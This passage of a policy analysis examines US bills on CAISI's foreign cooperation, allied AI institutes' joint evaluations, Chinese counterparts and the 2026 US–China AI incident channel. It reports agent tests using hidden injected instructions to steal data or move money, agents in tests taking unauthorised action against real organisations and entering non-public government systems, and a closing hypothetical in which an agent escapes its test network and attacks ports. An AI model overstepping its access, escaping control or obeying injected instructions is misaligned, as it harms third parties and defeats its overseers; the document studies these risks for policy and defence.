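The bill also regulates "temporary fellows", people who work for an agency without being federal employees. Before a fellow starts AI work under the bill, the fellow and the head of the agency must certify that the fellow will not perform "inherently governmental functions", tasks that only officials may carry out, such as setting policy or committing public money. The agency must send a copy of the certification to the White House budget office and the leaders of four congressional committees. Its inspector general must report each year on how many fellows the agency used, what they did and who paid them.

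None of this depends on nationality, so a British tester on secondment to CAISI would seem to qualify, although the interest in who pays suggests that the drafters were thinking of fellows funded by outside groups. She could run an evaluation but probably could not decide how the US government responded to the result. The paperwork would be the same for two weeks as for a year, which might discourage short visits. But Congress would learn about the foreign staff who had worked at CAISI, whereas the annual report under H.R. 9363 need not mention them. The Senate bill would also raise the number of technical experts whom NIST can hire outside the usual civil-service rules from 15 to 30, so NIST could more easily spare one to work abroad.

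### What the bar leaves open

Section 111 does not "prohibit a person" from taking part in an international standards body. Engineers from Google or a university could therefore attend standards meetings with Chinese counterparts without worrying about the coalition rules. This matters because some American companies held back from standards work after the government restricted exports to Huawei in 2019. The clause uses administrative law's definition of "person", which excludes federal agencies, so it would not protect NIST's staff. They would rarely need that protection, though, because an open standards body is not a coalition of like-minded governments.

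The bar keeps China out of coalitions but does not mention telephone calls, shared warnings or bilateral meetings. If CAISI had to warn Beijing about a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model, the coalition rules would not prevent it. The only obstacle in the bill would be the rule on resources, and a lawyer could reasonably conclude that a short warning is not a resource. S. 3952 is more flexible here than H.R. 9363, although it does not expressly authorize the director to give such a warning.

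Section 111's conditional bar names China but not Russia, Iran or North Korea. Officials would have to exclude those three as not like-minded or as failing the trust criteria, which no administration is likely to find difficult. But a future administration could, at least on paper, admit Russia more easily than China.

### What changed from the 2024 version

Much of this was added after the bill's first version, the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), which had similar trust criteria but fewer exclusions.

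| | April 2024, as introduced | February 2026, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must seek coalitions | Secretaries of commerce and state, White House science director | Head of NIST |
| Commitment to open international standards | Required of partners | Not a separate requirement |
| China | No specific bar | Barred until the trade finding |
| Centre's resources | No rule on adversaries | Closed to entities that four governments control |
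| Federal datasets | Sharing "limited" with harmful countries | No sharing with harmful countries |
| Incident data | Centre coordinates sharing with partners and allies | Not mentioned |

The bar on China entered the Senate's plans during 2024. The Future of Life Institute's comparison from that year already described conditions that China would have to meet. The coalition's aims also changed. In the first version, it would help governments around the world apply "artificial intelligence safety standards", while the 2026 text refers to promoting innovation and standards developed in the United States.

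For other institutes, the loss of incident sharing may matter most. The 2024 bill expressly directed the American institute to coordinate data on vulnerabilities and incidents with partners and allies. The 2026 list of functions is not exhaustive, so CAISI could still do this, but a director with a small budget will probably put the listed tasks first.

### Coalitions elsewhere: a House draft and the San Francisco Declaration

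The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 House draft by Obernolte and Trahan, also provides for coalitions that exclude China. Congress could enact it alongside H.R. 9363, since the draft deals with alliances between governments and H.R. 9363 with exchanges between institutes.

The State Department has meanwhile built a coalition without a new statute. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The partners are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains.

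Some reports called it a nine-government accord, including EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which followed the Financial Times. The difference seems to be Singapore, which is missing from the Financial Times' list as relayed in InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) but appears in the caption to a State Department photograph in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

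The signatories agreed to protect the goods, software, materials and knowledge in the AI supply chain, along with ports, communications and energy supplies, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026). They plan five working groups, including one on technology security. The declaration does not name China, as Bureaucracy Times noted, but it refers to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers. Chinese state media understood this as aimed at China, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the group "an exclusive small circle".

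This kind of exclusion works by choosing which countries to invite, without a trade test, a definition of an adversary or a legal bar that a later Congress could repeal. It is also looser. Bean reported in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics found the wider initiative non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in its membership, since it left out Canada and Mexico.

S. 3952 tells officials to use existing agreements where practicable, and Pax Silica would be an obvious candidate. For AI institutes, the main problem is its membership. Only six of the Network's ten members signed the Pax Silica declaration in November. Canada, France, Kenya and the European Union did not, although InternetUA reported that Washington expected the European Commission to join within days. A coalition of the signatories would have included Qatar and the Emirates but left out the Canadian institute,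 which already works with CAISI on testing.

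## What allied institutes have shared: joint tests, guidance and staff

Allied institutes began working together under powers their governments already had, without waiting for either bill. The American and British institutes have cooperated since April 2024, and the Network's members since November 2024. Their work so far is the best guide to what an exclusion clause would still allow and what an excluded institute would miss.

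### Britain and the United States

On 1 April 2024 the two governments agreed a memorandum of understanding. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on research and "explore personnel exchanges". They would also share information about all their activities, subject to national laws and contracts, so a company could use a contract to keep its secrets from an allied institute too.

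UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* described an agreement to "share model access and enable expert talent transfers", but the government's summary of the memorandum does not mention access to companies' models or commit anyone to moving staff.

Joint tests of company models followed within eight months. The institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before deployment. UK AISI dates the reports to 19 November and 18 December 2024. This went well beyond the single test on a public model that the institutes had promised in the memorandum.

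By September 2025 both institutes were helping Anthropic and OpenAI find and fix weaknesses in their models. The companies gave the British testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Such material is among the most sensitive that an institute holds.

The two governments renewed the partnership that month as part of a wider technology deal. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The new text gives the institutes a shared mission to promote "secure AI innovation", whereas the 2024 memorandum focused on safety. The institutes' tasks changed less than their stated mission. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*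 lists measurement methods and standards, a better understanding of the most advanced models, and "exchanging talent between the Institutes".

Developers have often dealt with both institutes. Microsoft, for example, announced agreements with each in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Parallel agreements probably make it easier for the two institutes to exchange information, although each contract could still limit what its institute may share.

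In 2026, the partner institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, and the institutes published their results a week later, before the planned release of its weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, a model receives a flaw in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and tries to turn it into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks as of June. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

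The institutes also asked K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if directed to and given initial access. The network had no active defenders, so the result is only weak evidence of how K3 would perform against better-protected companies.

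The comparison depended on special access to the American models, which the institutes tested with system-level safeguards switched off. A Chinese institute could have tested K3 as easily, but it could not have made this comparison without the American companies' help. The two institutes published joint scores without showing who ran which test, so it is hard to tell whether working together made the results more accurate or only quicker to produce.

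### Many promises of secondments, but no documented ones

Governments have repeatedly promised to exchange staff, but there is little public evidence that any exchanges took place. In 2024, Canada and Britain made one of the most concrete promises, to "facilitate professional exchanges and secondments" and share computing power, according to the Canadian government's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*. The British institute also offered its Canadian counterpart a share of its priority access to a national computing facility for their joint research. Large evaluations need a lot of computing power, so this access would help a new institute almost as much as experienced visitors would.

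Later agreements were vaguer about sharing staff. A memorandum of May 2026 between Britain and Australia would "open the door to staff exchanges", according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time (Australian government, 2026), so it may have had few people to send. In June, Britain and Germany agreed on "exchanges of knowledge and expertise" between their teams, according to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, but did not mention secondments.

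None of these announcements, or the American ones, gives the name of a person who moved, the number of posts or the length of a stay. UK AISI's list of its own news from February 2024 to October 2026 includes the partnerships but no completed exchange. This is only weak evidence that there were none, since an institute might see no reason to announce a six-month staff posting. H.R. 9363 would expressly authorise talent exchanges, but nobody outside government can judge from this record whether they work well or what they have put at risk.

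Staff have also worked together while staying at their own institutes. During the first joint test, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts met every week and debugged one another's code. Such meetings pass on some of the same practical knowledge as a secondment, and an institute can more easily control what its partners see.

### The Network and its members

The American institute founded the Network in November 2024 and held the first meeting in San Francisco. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. According to slides by Korea AISI, they divided their early work into three tracks: AI-generated content, testing, and assessing risks from advanced systems. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Network had no settled chair until July. The slides mention this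 alongside the change of administration in Washington and the renaming of the British institute.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that his country would use the role to make trust "the foundation of progress". In February 2026 NIST said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, as well as for rigorous measurement. The two countries' aims need not conflict on technical questions such as how to calculate a margin of error, but they could if members had to decide whose models to test or which results to publish.

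It is unclear how a government becomes a member. NIST and the British government both list the ten members without giving criteria for admission. A member evidently does not have to be a leader in AI, since Kenya belongs. Having an institute does not seem to be enough either, because Germany now has one but takes part only through the European Union. The simplest explanation is that the founders invited governments they wanted to work with.

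China is not a member of the Network, and no published rule excludes it. This informal approach is more flexible than the exception in H.R. 9363, because members could presumably invite a Chinese expert to one workshop without changing any law. But it also means that no published security standard applies to members, so membership does not prove that an institute can protect secrets.

### One model, three scores

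The Network has published three joint testing exercises. The United States helped lead the first but does not appear among the participants in the other two.

| | Pilot | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, Britain for cyberattacks |
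| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four main models, unnamed |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| American role | Joint leader | Not listed | Not listed, but others used CAISI's code |

The pilot is the clearest case of institutes running the same test and getting different results. The American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on a well-known set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples before each question and told it to reason step by step. The American team measured 96.4% and the British team 94.8%, each with a margin of about half a percentage point, but the Singaporean team measured 89.9%.

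The teams then exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They traced the difference in their scores to how their software extracted the final answer from the text and to the different limits they had set on answer length. After they fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. A team working alone might well have published Singapore's original figure, because it was plausible.

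The teams' results differed more on a reading comprehension test, and this time a bug was not the cause. The test scores how closely the model's answers match the correct ones. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. If a government had required a score of 80, the model would have passed only in the American team's test.

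The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes these results as lessons about method, since the tests were too easy to reveal much about Llama. Having partners mattered more for the mathematics result than for the reading one. A single institute could have tried all three reading prompts, which the teams had deliberately made different, but it is hard to look for a mistake in your own code when you have no reason to suspect one.

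The American team also tested Llama in 14 languages and found that it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But all the worked examples were in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. This problem led to the language exercise, in which members tested how well models followed safety rules in ten languages. According to Korea AISI's slides, the main difficulties were imperfect translation, subjective judgement in grading and the limits of automatic grading. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names nine members as participants, all but the United States.

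### Testing AI agents for fraud and data leaks

The same nine members took part in the agent exercise, the largest the Network had run by then. An agent is an AI system that plans a course of action and uses tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry it out. The Singaporean institute led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

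The testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Model A was larger, with private weights, and Model B was smaller, with open weights. The agents used simulated tools, so no real money or data could move. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or send money to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to get wrong, such as sending a document when several contacts had the same name.

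Native speakers graded the agents' actions. Model A passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages, and Model B passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the language exercise, where models only answered questions, the best results had reached about 99%. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

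The pass rate reflects more than safety, though, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such technical failures. Each agent attempted each task once in each language, so a difference of two percentage points meant only about three tasks. The French team concluded that testers should report each type of task separately, because a single average combines how cautious an agent is with how competent it is.

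Work on individual languages produced some of the most useful findings. When a harmless task contained a hidden malicious instruction, both models scored better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which handled Farsi, found that this was often because the models were less able to follow the instruction in Farsi, rather than because they were safer. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

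Translating the tasks required local knowledge. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks, some of which mentioned the mobile payment service M-Pesa. The Singaporean team replaced M-Pesa in the Hindi version with Airtel Money, which is familiar in India. In one Hindi task, an agent translated people's names into English and failed because the tool accepted only an exact match. Testers in a single country would struggle to catch such problems in nine languages.

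Network members had their own fluent speakers of Farsi and Mandarin, the main languages of Iran and China, so the Network could cover both languages without an institute from either country. The exercise therefore lost little language skill by excluding adversary states, though local testers would probably know more about the apps and frauds common in those countries.

The exercise also tested whether AI models could replace human graders. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders on about 23% of cases on average, and another on about 28%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the humans. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages in which many institutes would have no staff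 to check the grades.

Human graders also sometimes disagreed with one another, including about whether an agent could safely send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some of the institutes' figures differed too. The Canadian team gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and the French team gives it as 60%. Seah and colleagues do not explain the difference. One team may have left out cases that the graders could not assess, which would be enough to account for the gap.

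### Testing AI agents on cyberattacks

In the strand on cyberattacks, the British, Australian and EU institutes ran two open models, E and F, through security puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse what the agents did. The testers used CAISI's publicly available code to run 79 tasks from a set called InterCode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. In one series of standard runs, Model E solved about 68% of the InterCode tasks but only 11% of the Cybench ones. Model F solved 57% of the InterCode tasks and 8% of the Cybench ones.

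Each institute then changed different settings, such as the agent's instructions, its tools or the amount of text it could produce. Model E hit the text limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit barely raised its score because it mostly repeated itself in the extra text. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts.

Some failures were caused by faults in the tests, not by the agents. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Agents could still solve those tasks in other ways, but the faults may have made both models look less capable than they were.

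The strand's text also contains an error, despite the many partners involved. The detailed results show that Model E did worse when the testers raised the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F hardly changed. The list of key findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the mistake. An evaluator who read only the summary would learn the right general lesson, to tune the settings for each model, but would be wrong about which model the temperature affected.

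Unlike in the pilot, where several institutes repeated the same test, the partners in this strand mostly divided the work. That let them try more settings in the time available but made them less likely to find errors like Singapore's. A small network has to choose between the two approaches, and repeating a test seems more valuable when a government plans to act on the result.

### Shared guidance

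In February 2026 the members drew on this experience to publish guidance they agreed on, such as stating an evaluation's purpose and reporting its uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions they had not settled, including which information evaluators should share.

A longer document followed in July, when the Network met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer that test a model. Its most specific advice concerns elicitation. Evaluators should divide the questions into three separate sets:

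- a handful for trying things out;
- about 70–80% for improving the prompts and settings;
- the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

An evaluator who skips this step may adjust the prompts until they suit those particular questions, and the score will then exaggerate the model's ability. The document also tells evaluators to start with small runs, keep complete logs and check AI graders against human ones. Evaluators should investigate if their results differ substantially from the developer's, because a badly configured copy of a model can perform worse than the original.

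The document covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and studies of whether AI helps people do harm. These are the areas where mistakes would matter most for security and where members have the most reason to keep their methods private. The Network plans to work on agents next.

The United States has strongly influenced the guidance, even though it did not take part in two of the exercises. The July document builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to automated evaluations, and refers readers to a joint British and American paper on analysing logs. NIST said in February that the members' consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. This influence may be the Network's main benefit to Washington, since foreign evaluators who adopt American methods will produce results that American agencies and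 companies can use.

The Canadian institute, which favours openness about a test's purpose and method, has issued guidance on the unsettled question of what else to disclose. It asks evaluators to report the exact model and settings, and the limits of the result. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The model's true ability could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 is not clearly better. Evaluators should also disclose conflicts of interest, including any relationship with the developer. By that standard, CAISI would need to disclose that promoting American AI is part of its job.

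The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result but nothing that would help an attacker. Developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. "Trusted actors", such as governments and oversight bodies, fall between these two groups and may receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The guidance names the Network's members as possible recipients of methods for breaking a model's safeguards.

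Exclusion would matter most for this middle group. A Chinese developer could receive a warning about its own model, but neither it nor a Chinese institute would see material that members share only with one another. It is unknown how much such material they have exchanged. The Canadian text recommends careful vetting for the most dangerous datasets but does not explain who would vet a fellow member or how.

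### What companies kept from allies

The three joint exercises relied almost entirely on open models and public test questions, and the agent exercise concealed the names of its models. This made cooperation easier, because no developer had to share its secrets with nine governments. But readers cannot tell which product passed only 23% of the safety tasks or check whether its developer has since improved it.

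Companies also kept control over sharing in other ways. Scale AI, an American data and testing company, agreed to develop evaluations with the US institute and said developers would be able to share their results with institutes around the world "if desired". This would save developers from repeating the same test in every country, but it would also let them keep embarrassing results from most of the Network.

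Britain and the United States have jointly tested unreleased models because the developers gave both countries access. The Network as a whole has mostly shared methods, translation and labour. An ally without its own agreements with developers therefore has much less access to unreleased models, even though no law excludes it.

Britain's AI institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found it much better than its predecessors at simulated attacks with many steps. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She wanted to cooperate more with France, Germany and Canada, and said that Britain would publish best practice in July. But the July document dealt mainly with simpler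 tests than the ones that had attracted this interest.

Allied institutes have also shared some valuable lessons by publishing them. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and in October it published an analysis of why this happened. Any institute that runs similar tests can learn from the incident, whether or not it belongs to the Network.

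The limits on company material in S. 3952 would affect even joint evaluations by Britain and the United States, while H.R. 9363 would give companies more freedom to consent to sharing. Under either bill, the Canadian or Japanese institute would still need an American developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

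## China's institutes and the US–China talks of 2026

China has no single body that does what CAISI does. The closest match in name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of research bodies launched in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. It is a network of organisations, not a government testing agency, though it presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the national AI institutes. It has mainly represented Chinese experts at international meetings, while its members do the testing.

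### Who the Chinese counterpart would be

The association's members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Its best-known participants include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. The association therefore has good access to the government but no authority to speak for it.

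| Body | Tie to the state | Work most like CAISI's |
|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Several state-backed members | Talks to foreign institutes |
| CAICT | Belongs to the industry ministry | Tests models and helps write standards |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed | Tests for severe risks, but also builds models |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed | Evaluates models, but also builds them |
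| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulator | Requires security assessments before public launch |

An American tester would find the Shanghai laboratory's work the most familiar. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The laboratory then tested leading models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Some models crossed yellow lines, but none crossed a red line.

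The Cyberspace Administration's assessments are compulsory, unlike CAISI's tests, and deal largely with what a chatbot may tell the public. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for at least 90% of the sampled answers to be acceptable. Answers fail if they contain banned political content, discrimination or privacy violations. If the two countries exchanged results from these tests, CAISI would learn little about whether a model could attack a power grid.

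CAICT is the clearest case for the exception in H.R. 9363, because it belongs to the government, tests models and works on standards. The association is a harder case, because it resembles CAISI in its diplomatic role but not in its daily work. This difference would probably matter little, since the bill would not authorise CAISI's director to work with either body.

Other rules already complicate contact with some of the association's members. In March 2025 the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, so Americans need a licence to send it controlled technology. A meeting with the association could therefore include an organisation that CAISI's own department treats as a security risk.

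### China's projects and the countries that work with both sides

China is building its own group of partners, mostly outside the Network. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested basing it in Shanghai. A year later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These projects focus more on access to technology and training than on tests of dangerous capabilities. Governments with little computing power and no domestic AI company may find this more attractive than what the Network offers.

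Singapore has gone furthest in working with both sides. It belongs to the Network and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but also holds regular talks with China on digital policy. In April 2025 it hosted a conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. Contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

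The conference worked because researchers could discuss its subject openly. They can agree that the field needs better ways to detect deception in models without revealing which models deceived them. Singapore has handled secret material separately, with partners it trusts. Neither American bill would punish a partner simply for having contact with China. If one did, CAISI would lose Singapore, one of its most capable collaborators.

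European governments in the Network have also kept some contact with China. Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit in November 2023, where China signed the closing declaration, and France and China issued a joint statement on AI in May 2024. But because China is not in the Network, its testers miss the members' working calls and learn about their methods from publications and occasional meetings.

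### From the Beijing summit to the September agreement

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no regular meetings followed. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists discussing the summit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were.

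The next step came on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and their teams focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round.

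In New York, the United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American side kept chip export controls out of the AI discussion, and Beijing did not immediately accept the proposal. Leaving out the controls made agreement easier, since China wants them lifted and the United States regards them as a security measure. *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (Sing Tao Daily, 2026) lists AI agents that escape human control among the main risks under discussion.

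Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The military memorandum is separate from the AI channel, though both could apply if an AI system attacked a military network.

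The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using its preferred term for AI. It said both leaders had agreed to the term, but the Chinese announcements kept "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean the same systems, but an official who took the American term literally might think the dialogue covered only models far more advanced than today's.

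The agreement left the most important practical questions open. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The American proposal in New York had covered incidents that threaten national security. That is a high threshold, and each government would judge for itself whether an incident had reached it.

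Washington also set limits on where the talks could lead. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios, who may soon oversee senior CAISI staff, accepts talks between governments. A technical role for CAISI would therefore not contradict his position, but a joint standard binding American companies clearly would.

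Chinese commentators wanted more detailed commitments. In early October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described three possible subjects for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The governments could define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. They could agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen if a government failed to report one. They could also bring more countries into the discussion. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that the September talks had been short of time and that the two sides planned to discuss specific issues in November.

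Describing the American agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, as well as ways to keep humans in charge, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing models before release is CAISI's central task. The administration was thus planning to discuss this work with China while a bill before Congress would have withheld permission for CAISI to discuss it with a Chinese institute.

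### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the two governments held a separate AI round in November. They had not announced a date as of 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year.

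At that meeting, Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", according to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). That account does not mention a separate meeting of AI officials. Five days later, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri still described the round as planned for November.

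Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was the main result the Americans announced, and it goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account has only the general phrase about human control, so it is uncertain how far Beijing thinks it has committed itself.

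Officials may have held an AI round alongside the summit without announcing it. No list of participants is public, and there is no sign that CAISI or the Chinese association took part. Neither government has published who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger an alert or what the recipient should do next. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle these points.

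Running the talks through trade officials helps because Bessent and He have direct access to their leaders and already meet often. But a dispute over something else could also harm the AI talks. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. A warning system should keep working after a truce collapses, and that is more likely if a permanent technical office runs it.

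### A worked example: an American model escapes

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent on cyberattack tasks. The agent finds a way out of the test network, rents computers with stolen payment details and starts breaking into Chinese ports' systems. Chinese engineers see a very capable attacker using American addresses, and they have no reason to think the attack is an accident.

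Milder versions of this have already happened. EconoTimes reported that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that provides health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. It is unclear whether the new channel would have applied if the service had been Chinese. The incident probably did not threaten national security, but the model gained access that its developer had not intended, and Chinese commentators want the two sides to report events of this kind.

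#### Who would warn whom

The developer would probably be the first to know. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Even 24 hours is a long delay when an AI agent can run continuously. A company with a testing agreement would have good reason to call CAISI sooner, because CAISI's staff might already know the model.

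A federal official would then have to decide whether to alert Beijing. Treasury negotiated the channel, but it isn't known whether Treasury, the State Department or the White House would operate it, or which Chinese official would receive the warning. The Chinese official would have to pass it to the Cyberspace Administration or to China's national computer emergency team, which could contact the ports. If each handover took three hours, the ports might not hear until the next day.

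#### What a useful warning contains

| Detail | What the recipient could do | Likely source | Risk of sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start time, known targets and a statement that the attack is unintended | Avoid treating it as an act of war | Developer, US government | Low |
| Network addresses, accounts and file fingerprints | Find and block the agent | Developer, cloud companies | Moderate |
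| Whether the agent copied the model's weights | Judge whether the developer can switch it off | Developer | Moderate |
| The software flaws it is using | Repair or disconnect systems | Developer, CAISI | High until a repair exists |
| How it behaves when blocked | Prepare for its next step | Developer, CAISI | High, because it reveals abilities |

Whether the agent copied the weights matters most. If the agent still depends on the model on the company's servers, the company can stop the attack by cutting the connection, and the ports then only need help with the damage. If the agent has copied the weights to other computers, the company can no longer stop it alone, and the Chinese responders need almost everything in the table.

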